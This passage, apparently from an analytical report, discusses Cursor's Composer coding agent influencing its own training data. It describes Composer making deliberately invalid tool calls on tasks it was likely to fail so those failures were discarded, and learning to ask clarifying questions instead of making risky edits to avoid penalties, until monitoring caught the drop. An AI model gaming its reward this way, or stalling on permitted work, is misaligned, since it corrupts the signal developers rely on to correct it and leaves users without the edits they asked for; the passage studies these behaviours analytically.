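| Composer | Users' responses, filtered by Cursor's rules | As often as every five hours | Tests before release, comparisons between versions and monitoring |

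Cursor's Composer is the most direct example of a deployed agent affecting its own training data to its advantage. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

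Ordinary reinforcement could teach Composer to make broken calls on hard tasks without any foresight, though Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" the trick. Suppose Composer makes a proper attempt at a hard task 99% of the time and a broken call 1% of the time. Failed attempts get a negative reward, so training makes attempts less likely and shifts some of their probability to broken calls, which get zero reward.

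The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. This resembles the planner that skips an inspection because a bad result could only count against it. Some of the questions were presumably useful, so this problem was harder to spot than the first, and nobody could identify it from a single conversation. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

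In both cases, Composer gained by avoiding a penalty, not by loosening a constraint. The broken calls are still better evidence than the policing simulations that an incentive affected behaviour, because random formatting errors would not be concentrated on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Comparing how often it made broken calls on those tasks before and after the fix would test this. A sharp drop would show that the discard rule had encouraged the broken calls, but not that Composer had anticipated the effect on its training.
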